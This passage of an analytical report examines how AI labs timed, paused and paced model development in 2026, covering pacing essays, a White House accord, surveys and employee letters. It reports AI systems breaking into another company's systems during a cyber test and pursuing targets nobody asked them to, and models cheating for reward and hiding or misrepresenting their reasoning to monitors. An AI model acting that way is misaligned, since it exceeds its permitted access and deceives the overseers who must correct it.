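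Executives' ambition is the hardest explanation to test for the 2026 launches, because nobody has said who chose the dates or what they argued about. The older cases show that ambition alone can lead to a rushed launch. OpenAI's leaders rushed out ChatGPT to avoid coming second, when Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had no seat on the board and the product had no customers to lose. When both labs launched in September 2026, their leaders were publicly asking for everyone to slow down, which is compatible with wanting to be ahead until everyone does.

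Finally, the models may have been ready. That explains much about September, when several labs had finished products in private testing at once, without assuming competitive pressure. It explains less about the earlier cases. OpenAI had the model behind ChatGPT ready for months before a rumour about Anthropic prompted its release, and it released GPT-4o while testers still needed more time. Readiness is also partly the lab's own decision, since someone has to decide how much testing is enough. The technology determines the earliest possible launch date, and in the best-documented launches, fear of a particular rival made executives unwilling to wait much longer. Reuters' three sources suggest the same was true of Opus 5.5, and that the rival mattered because of customers. The evidence on Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 is too weak to show whether they were responses to a rival or ordinary releases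 of finished models.

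## Case reports of models delayed, paused or withheld

OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT and GPT-4o, but it and Anthropic have also held models back, sometimes within days of launching something else. A lab that waits may be resisting the usual pressures, or it may have found that it loses less by waiting than it appears to. To tell which, we need to know what the lab stopped doing, because a company can postpone a training run without losing any customers that year.

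### Holding back before 2026

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only the smallest version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. Larger versions followed in May and August. OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then the delay offered very little protection, because two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own copy of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI gave up little by staging the release, since it had nothing to sell in 2019.

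Anthropic says it trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. It opened Claude to customers only in March 2023, when the gap between Claude and other companies' public models had narrowed. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT by then, so Anthropic had lost the chance to be first, and its delay had not prevented a race.

OpenAI held GPT-4 back for about seven months after training ended in August 2022. The company said it spent six of those months making the model safer, with advice from more than 50 outside experts. Microsoft's Bing search engine ran on GPT-4 for the last five weeks before its release. A lab can more easily delay its best model when it has another one to launch, and OpenAI had ChatGPT, built on an older model, to keep it ahead of its rivals.

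### Delays that only look like restraint

Labs sometimes delay a model because it isn't good enough yet, and such a delay isn't evidence of caution. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed Behemoth, the largest model in its Llama 4 series, because engineers were struggling to improve it. In April 2025 Musk promised subscribers an early version of Grok 3.5 within a week. xAI never released a model by that name, and it launched Grok 4 in July. The simplest explanation is that Grok 3.5 wasn't ready.

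Google may have delayed Gemini Ultra for both reliability and safety reasons. In December 2023 The Information reported that Google had postponed Gemini's launch events because the model handled some non-English requests unreliably. Google announced Gemini a few days later but held back the largest version until February, saying it was still completing safety checks. A company has an obvious reason to prefer the safety explanation in public. That explanation is easier to believe when the lab says what it found and which work it stopped, and when the model is clearly good enough to sell.

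Other delays came from the US government, which in the summer of 2026 forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models and asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic was already offering its models, so the order is not evidence of whether the company was willing to wait. OpenAI had more freedom to refuse because it received a request, not an order, though perhaps not much, since the government was prepared to issue orders. These cases are good evidence that a government can change a release date, but they don't help to separate the influence of investors, researchers and executives.

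### What the labs paused in 2026

The clearest pauses that labs chose for safety came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Lab and date | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting security flaws | General release, but not internal use | Seven weeks until Anthropic announced plans for a wider release | Anthropic, although its safety framework did not require it |
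| OpenAI, August | A security incident, and signs that Astra might be dangerously capable | Reinforcement learning for the models next in line for deployment | Two weeks | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, August | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, November | A higher standard of security and alignment that it had set itself | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic |
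| Anthropic, November | Concern about AI speeding up AI research | Use of each new frontier model in research on later ones | 14 days per model | Anthropic |

In July, during an internal test of cyber skills, OpenAI's models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Separately, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported on August 7 that OpenAI was pausing some work because Astra's cyber skills might have reached the "critical" level.

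OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cited both events as reasons for stronger safeguards. The company was securing the environments in which it trains and tests models, extending its monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and doing more alignment research. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that the pause lasted two weeks while OpenAI tightened and tested those environments, and that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described a pause in frontier training, whereas ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) more cautiously referred to "some" training.

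Astra went on sale on September 3, 16 days after that statement and 27 days after OpenAI first said it was slowing the model. The hold on the largest run could have affected pace more, because such a run would probably have produced OpenAI's next advance. But the hold could not delay anything before the date the run would otherwise have started, which outsiders do not know.

Two more pauses came to light in September. Anthropic disclosed one around September 1, the day it released Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI began an 11-day halt on September 20 and released its two cheaper GPT-6 models two days into it, so a halt in one part of a lab evidently does not prevent a launch from another.

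A shortage of computing power may have made pausing easier that month. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Astra was so popular that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. OpenAI could have used chips freed by a pause in training to serve customers, so pausing would have cost less than usual. There is no sign that OpenAI paused for this reason, and the August pause came before Astra was on sale.

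No such incident prompted Anthropic's delay in November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei explains that the company had decided its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it had at the time. It therefore moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Starting on time would have broken the new standard, so what needs explaining is why Anthropic raised it.

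Amodei uses "we" throughout his account and does not say who proposed or opposed the delay. Public shareholders probably had no part in it, because Anthropic had already mentioned a similar delay in its prospectus. The share price rose on November 30, too late to influence the decision.

Unlike the six-week delay, the 14-day wait applies to every new frontier model. Suppose a lab finishes such a model every 70 days and cannot begin the next until it has used the last one in research. Adding 14 days stretches the cycle to 84 days and cuts the number of generations a year from 5.2 to 4.3. In practice the loss would be smaller, since researchers can keep using the older model while they wait. A fixed wait therefore has a small effect now, but it would have a larger one if AI research sped up rapidly. If AI eventually shortened the cycle to 14 days, the same wait would double it.

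Customers would hardly have noticed most of these pauses. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that Anthropic's current models stayed on sale during the delay. Even in April, when the company withheld a product that people would have bought, it launched a weaker one nine days later. The labs mostly gave up future capability instead of present sales. That is a real sacrifice for a company that expects its next model to help build the one after it, but it shows little about how labs respond to pressure from customers.

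### How Amodei came to argue for pacing

Amodei had been warning about AI for months before he proposed slowing it down. In January he published a 38-page essay that, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), predicted civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and intelligently. He wanted governments to start with laws that made labs disclose more, then use what they learned to write stricter rules. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* called this dangerously naive, because by Amodei's own estimate "powerful AI" was only one or two years away. Later that year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei himself complained about the speed of government, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

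In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for going further. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of AI agents had worked together against targets nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group that behaved no better could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also argued that every lab should act as if the incident had happened to it, since milder incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

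He also explained in the essay why he had seen little sense in the pause that critics proposed in 2023. He argued that labs would have had nothing useful to do with the time, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying their dangers, in his view, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that researchers can now learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong. If slowing down gave labs an extra year or two before models became critically capable, and they spent it on alignment, he thought they could greatly reduce the risk.

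This argument depends on how much a lab would learn while waiting. If the important failures appear only in much stronger models, the lab will learn less from today's models than Amodei expects. If weaker forms of those failures are already visible, as he thinks the Hugging Face incident shows, waiting is worth much more than it was in 2023.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
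2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Embedded evaluators could confirm to a lab's rivals that it was keeping a promise to go slowly, though they would not slow the lab down themselves. As a precedent, some banks have government supervisors working alongside their staff. The second step is legally difficult because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back production. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. These legal limits may help explain why the labs paused one at a time in 2026.

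### What the other executives agreed to

Three days before Amodei's essay appeared, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described OpenAI's appeals for a slowdown. Siddiqui, citing Bloomberg, writes that Altman had also raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival labs at an OpenAI staff meeting, after resignations and public warnings from former researchers. So Altman was probably not just following Amodei when he endorsed the essay.

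Altman also favored pacing development without halting it. According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and warned against both concentrating AI in a few hands and losing control of it. He said in an interview reported in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves.

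OpenAI's plans were harder to reconcile with a slower pace. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published nine days after Amodei's essay, called for shared international standards. It also described the company's first goal, which included building an automated AI researcher, using it to work on alignment, and keeping people involved in the process. Amodei had named AI that builds AI as his main reason for slowing down, and thought labs should pursue it very carefully, if at all. Both men supported pacing, but OpenAI's plan for safety relied on the development that worried Amodei most.

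Chen (2026) notes in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that Musk and Hassabis also endorsed slower development. Such an endorsement requires little sacrifice unless a change of schedule follows. Musk signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause and announced xAI less than four months later.

### The White House accord

On September 29, executives from six companies signed a joint commitment with President Trump at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls", to have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls worked, and to set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors'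 reports. The controls include protections against AI systems gaining access they should not have, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and planned to name about ten people to oversee it. The signatories left open the possibility of turning its steps into law later. Duball reads the outcome as a decision to stay with self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

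The accord does not limit the pace of development, so a lab could meet every commitment that Rugaber and colleagues describe while training its next model as fast as its chips allowed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The White House had little reason to ask for more on a day when, as The Straits Times reported, Trump was also backing a rapid expansion of data centres.

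The board committees will also matter more at some companies than at others. Zuckerberg and Musk control the votes that elect their boards, so a committee that received an alarming audit could not remove either man. Anthropic's board already had a safety and risk committee. The audits would do little to reassure rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can coordinate their pace when each soon finds out if the other has sped up. But the auditors would report to a lab's own directors on whether its controls work, so competitors would not learn from the audits whether the lab had started a new training run.

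### The proposals of November 30

Amodei welcomed the accord because it supported something close to his first step, and by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In Part 2 of his essay, he proposed a law with five principles. Labs would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. To limit speed, the law would also stop AI from taking over its own improvement completely and would pace frontier development as a whole. He presented Anthropic's delay and its other voluntary measures as first steps towards following such a law before it existed.

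He still rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, people would lose its benefits, and he believed labs could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. He didn't say what evidence would change the company's mind, so outsiders would find it hard to hold Anthropic to this promise.

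OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and Brockman wrote that keeping people in control was a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. They wanted these limits to change over time, and they wanted labs to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new capability threshold. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason for limiting even well-behaved AI: something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control.

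Downes (2026) writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that OpenAI's statement refers to perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. Used alone, perplexity would be a poor basis for a speed limit, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without improving its perplexity. The limit could therefore miss the stage of training that OpenAI paused in August. Downes thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits.

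### Would pacing hand the lead to China?

Critics of a slowdown argue that Chinese labs would use the time to catch up. Amodei wrote that American frontier labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and rarely more than a few months ahead of each other.

| Anthropic's lead over a rival | Share of the lead that a six-week delay uses up |
|---|---|
| 3 months, over an American lab | 46% |
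| 6 months, over a Chinese lab | 23% |
| 12 months, over a Chinese lab | 12% |

A delay by one company threatens that company's position more than its country's, since the other American labs carry on. Anthropic had made a similar point before Amodei's September essay, arguing that a pause by one lab would merely change who was in front. The China objection is weak against what Anthropic did in November, but much stronger against Amodei's eventual goal of having all the leading American labs slow down together.

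He replies that the United States can hold China back by other means, mainly export controls on advanced chips, and has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees and notes that Amodei backs three bills for this purpose. If controls slowed Chinese labs as much as pacing slowed American ones, the lead would stay the same. But that depends on the controls working, and starting a pause before anyone knows whether they work would be risky.

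### Protecting the companies already in front

Another complaint is that rules suit the companies that help write them. Chen argues that Amodei's call gave the largest labs a chance to present themselves as the natural choice to write safety rules, which they can afford to follow and smaller competitors can't. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up with $100 million in sales. Chen also reports that 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to pass safety laws without shielding the leading companies from competition.

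In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's account of a commercial race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning that race, preparing to go public, and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A leading company benefits from any rule that keeps competitors in their current positions, whatever its motives for proposing the rule.

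This charge fits the general idea of Amodei's proposal better than it fits the details. He wants a federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite on both points. His rules are also aimed at companies that train frontier models, which very few start-ups can afford to do. Still, a firm worried about catastrophe and a firm worried about its competitors could both ask for industry-wide limits, so the request alone can't show which kind of firm is asking.

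### Election-season theatre

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, dismissed the September calls for a slowdown as election-season theatre. The timing gave his claim some support. Public promises are an easy way to discourage a law, and the executives spoke out less than two months before the midterm elections, while legislators were looking for ways to crack down on their companies. The accord followed about five weeks before the vote.

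But OpenAI had paused training in August, before the September calls, and Anthropic announced its delay to pretraining after the election. Neither company needed to do this if the only purpose was to get through the campaign. The labs may still have been trying to influence legislation, which mattered after the election too. But if the aim was to prevent a strict law, it is odd that Amodei published a proposal for one.

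### Are the steps too small?

Some of the people most worried about AI agree with Amodei about the danger but think his response is too small. In September he said that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. A six-week delay is about 12% of one year and 6% of two. It gains even that much time only if pretraining sets the timetable, and a lab can also improve its existing models through reinforcement learning while it waits.

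In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but disagreed with it about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and Lifland reads him as believing that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough. Lifland expects making the risks that small to take many years, even with AI helping with the research. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown that long would need China's agreement.

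He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China's government seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing, while looking for ways to slow China too. Amodei also wants international coordination, but he does not want American labs to stop while their government seeks it.

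The weakness in Lifland's plan is that a pause meant to show good faith also gives Chinese labs time to catch up, and the closer they come, the less they gain from a deal that holds everyone back. Amodei avoids this danger by asking for less, but an extra year or two would still use up the whole American lead, which he puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. His plan therefore also fails unless China slows down, either by agreement or because it can't get the chips.

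## What researchers want, what they are rewarded for and when they have changed the pace

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long a slowdown should last, but a lab would need its researchers' cooperation to carry out either plan. Many of them now say they would prefer a slower pace, but they are rewarded with pay, status and shares for going faster.

### What surveys have found

In late 2023 AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. About 15% of the people it contacted replied. In one question, the group asked respondents which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in pace affected all projects equally.

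| Preferred rate of progress | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Much faster | 15.6% |

Only about 35% wanted slower progress, while 38% wanted faster, even though the question's assumption meant that respondents didn't have to imagine a rival getting ahead if they chose to slow down.

Opinion seems to have moved since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Some of the increase may come from the question's focus on frontier development, because a researcher could want slower work on the most capable models and faster work on medical imaging, for example. But some researchers very likely changed their minds after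 a year in which models broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems.

Surveys also find more fear of extinction when they include a direct question about it. A team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question about what worried them most. The team's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation) concludes that for the most part they are not. Tech Brew (2025) reported that researchers in the survey who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development. That makes sense, because someone who expects the technology to arrive anyway will see less point in waiting.

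*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on longer interviews with 25 researchers in 2025, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewers invited 182 people, some because they had written about self-improving AI and others because earlier participants recommended them, so this share is not an estimate for the whole field. The academics interviewed were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier labs.

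*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's account of meeting safety specialists that October, suggests that academics are cautious because of the "AI winters", when the field lost its reputation after researchers promised more than they could deliver. Academics have distrusted predictions ever since. The essay also mentions researchers who expect AI to surpass people at every mental task soon, yet seem to live as they did before. A worried answer to a survey may therefore be a poor guide to what a person will do at work.

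### The letter of July 2026

Employees of the frontier labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on July 28. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI research. They do not ask any lab to slow down now. They explain that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together don't exist yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) adds that the labs want a neutral party to verify any slowdown and hold every company to the same rules.

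The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) quotes an early count by Andrew Trask, who took the number of employees from LinkedIn.

| Lab | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
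|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

Meta had 62 signatures in a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was missing.

These shares probably understate support among researchers, because LinkedIn's employee counts also include lawyers, recruiters and salespeople. Denain and Hutcheson, of the research group Epoch AI, found that hiring for sales roles had risen sharply at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If 40% of Anthropic's employees worked on models, and only they had signed, about 25% of them would have signed. The real figure would be lower, since the signatories include a recruiter and an account executive. Even 25% would be far below the nine in ten OpenAI employees who demanded Altman's return in 2023.

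The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division signed the letter, as did Amodei. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios. So staff weren't confronting their managers. The signatories made a request only of the government, and the employers could support it without changing their schedules. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, chose to remain anonymous, which suggests that they saw some risk in signing or wanted privacy.

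Mowshowitz thinks the organisers chose about the strongest wording that so many people would sign. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, called it "softpedaling" and disliked phrases such as "may need the option". The signatories want different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race, while a colleague who also signed said they were not in favour of stopping. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. The signatures are good evidence of support for preparing to slow down, but much weaker evidence of support for actually slowing down.

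Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wishes they were harder to find, though finding them was presumably still his job.

The government's first response was discouraging. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury's view in September that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The letter gives the same reason why no company can slow down alone.

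### Staff who fear their own models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about the internal debates. They said on November 24 that many employees of the two labs no longer believed the labs' strongest unreleased models were safe to release. Reinforcement learning had made the models better at cheating to earn rewards, and some models now hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

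"Many" is imprecise, and people who talk to reporters are likely to be more alarmed than their colleagues, but other accounts from that autumn are similar. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes an October conference of lab researchers, executives and activists as warm on the surface, with fear "bordering on panic" underneath.

Staff at both labs were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would protect the public from some misuse but, as with Mythos Preview, wouldn't necessarily slow the lab's own research. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Staff may have influenced the delay Anthropic announced six days later. The article can't have caused it, because the spokesperson had already mentioned a pretraining delay.

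Several employees also said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Most of these employees presumably owned shares too.

### What researchers gain from speed

Fortune (2025) reported that some of OpenAI's top researchers earned more than $10 million a year and that the company had offered some of them $2 million to stay. Google DeepMind reportedly barred some departing researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months, while continuing to pay them. In the summer of 2025, according to The New York Times, Meta hired a 24-year-old researcher with a package worth about $250 million over four years. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards in 2025 averaged about $1.5 million per employee.

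Employees' shares can become worth much more than their salaries. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and the stock market valued it at $1.23 trillion just before the announcement of November 30, 2026. An employee who received $1 million in shares at the earlier price would have had somewhat less than $20 million, because the company issued new shares in between.

On the earlier estimates, a six-week delay would by itself cost someone with $10 million in Anthropic shares about $110,000, while losing a tenth of the company's future profits to rivals would cost them about $1 million. If every lab delayed together, they would lose only the $110,000. Researchers who own shares therefore have a financial reason to prefer a joint slowdown to a lone one, which is also the position in the July letter. Those who signed it may be sincere, but we can't tell from the letter how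 much income they would give up for a slower pace.

Reputation also gives researchers a reason to move fast. Other labs will pay more for someone who has worked on the leading model, and public rankings make the leader easy to identify. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4, tuned for conversation, reached second place on LMArena, a site where users vote on anonymous chatbots' answers. The version Meta released ranked far lower. Anyone whose standing depends on such a ranking has a reason to tune models for it and to launch before a newer model overtakes theirs.

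Computing power may matter even more, because researchers can't test ideas without it. Zuckerberg said in 2025 that recruits asked to manage as few people and get as many chips as possible. Safety researchers compete for the same chips. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people. Fortune reported the next year that the team never received that much.

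AI researchers and engineers consider more than money when choosing where to work. In 2025 SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. Anthropic's reputation for safety probably attracted some of them, but the company was also growing quickly, which made its shares financially attractive.

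### From open papers to trade secrets

For years AI companies published much of their best work. In 2017 Google researchers published a paper describing the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. OpenAI built GPT on it. Publishing helped the companies recruit, because scientists wanted credit they could take to another job.

Labs shared less of their research as their models became products. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used, citing both competition and safety. The Washington Post reported that Google told its AI researchers that year to share papers only after the company had turned the work into products. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was holding back important papers on generative AI for six months. Denain and Hutcheson had to study the labs' job advertisements for clues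 about what the companies were planning.

Publishing a method speeds up other groups' work. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the method secret. About four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its training method. Other groups were reproducing parts of that method within weeks. OpenAI's secrecy had delayed its competitors by months at most.

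Secrecy does not necessarily slow the field. Labs that can't read one another's results waste time repeating the same experiments, but secrecy also gives each lab the chance of a lead, and so a reason to race. In Gan's model, the labs slowed down only when they published everything at once and no lead was possible. Companies also disagree about how open to be. Willison reports that 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, signed a letter in July 2026 defending open models. OpenAI signed later, while Anthropic did not sign and published a response that stressed the dangers of misuse.

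Secrecy also makes researchers depend more on shares and on their standing within the company, because scientists who can't publish get less credit from outsiders. If a rival's method isn't in any paper, the quickest way to learn it may be to hire someone who knows it. That helps explain the enormous offers and DeepMind's restrictions on leaving. Researchers became harder to replace as their work became less public, which should have strengthened their position in arguments with management.

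### Letters and resignations before 2026

Google's staff changed a company decision in 2018. About 4,000 signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and around a dozen resigned. Google did not renew the contract. The employees were objecting to one specific contract, which was a tiny part of Google's business. Other companies took over the work, so the protest had less effect on the military than on Google.

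The OpenAI resignations of 2024 were about safety more generally. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the superalignment team, left in May, days after the launch of GPT-4o. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team. The public learned that month that departing employees had risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

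On June 4, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter known as "A Right to Warn". Six of them were anonymous, according to The Hill. They argued that without effective government oversight, staff were among the few people able to hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from doing so. According to Engadget, they wanted no retaliation, an anonymous way to report risks, a culture of open criticism, and an end to agreements that stop people from speaking.

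They achieved part of this. OpenAI had dropped the threat to people's shares shortly before the letter appeared, and California's law on frontier AI now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. An effect on release dates is much harder to find. OpenAI did postpone GPT-4o's new voice feature by a month that June, but it said it needed better filters and more server capacity, and nothing links the delay to the letter. The signatories wanted to be able to speak about a slower pace but had not asked for one. Two years later, far more people were speaking about it.

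### The departures of 2026

In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described more departures at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, including an Anthropic researcher who left partly to write poetry. OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team the same week. By August it had also lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems, its chief futurist and a former leader of its safety teams.

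That month OpenAI paused some of its training. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of the company's researchers would have left without the pause. If he is right, researchers changed the pace of a frontier lab without having to issue an ultimatum.

This is plausible. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, so a lab that stopped all its research for that long would still make more progress overall if the pause kept people responsible for more than 4% of the year's progress. OpenAI stopped only part of its training, so keeping even fewer people would have made up for the lost work. On this account, a pause might not slow the lab at all compared with losing the researchers.

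But Freedman was an outsider describing something that did not happen. OpenAI had an obvious reason to pause after its models had broken into Hugging Face, whether or not anyone was threatening to leave. The break-in also alarmed staff, so the two explanations overlap. A source told Axios, in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), that the incident had set off a broader shift in thinking at the labs, with "a lot of real concern" among researchers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training partly in response to such concern. Staff pressure likely contributed, but none of these accounts describes a meeting or message in which researchers changed an executive's mind.

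OpenAI did not hold back for long. According to Nolan, the company told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

On September 8 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He had signed the July letter, and he now wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, staff at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while staff at Anthropic understood them but felt they had to be first because no rival would be as careful. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

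Two of Anthropic's senior safety researchers publicly agreed with him and stayed in their jobs. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Paul Christiano, an influential alignment researcher, also saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

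Four days after Coxon resigned, the heads of the four biggest labs endorsed slower development. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* presents their statements as following his resignation, and they probably would have drawn less attention without it. But his resignation can't have been the whole cause, because Amodei had already signed the July letter and Altman had already told the White House that AI might need to be paced. It may have led executives to speak sooner, but Anthropic and OpenAI still released new models later that month.

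### Does leaving slow a lab more than staying?

Coxon urged other researchers not to keep their heads down just because "it's happening anyway". The usual reply is that someone less worried will replace any researcher who leaves. The lab would then lose a critic and move just as fast, or even faster, because nobody would ask for more time to run tests.

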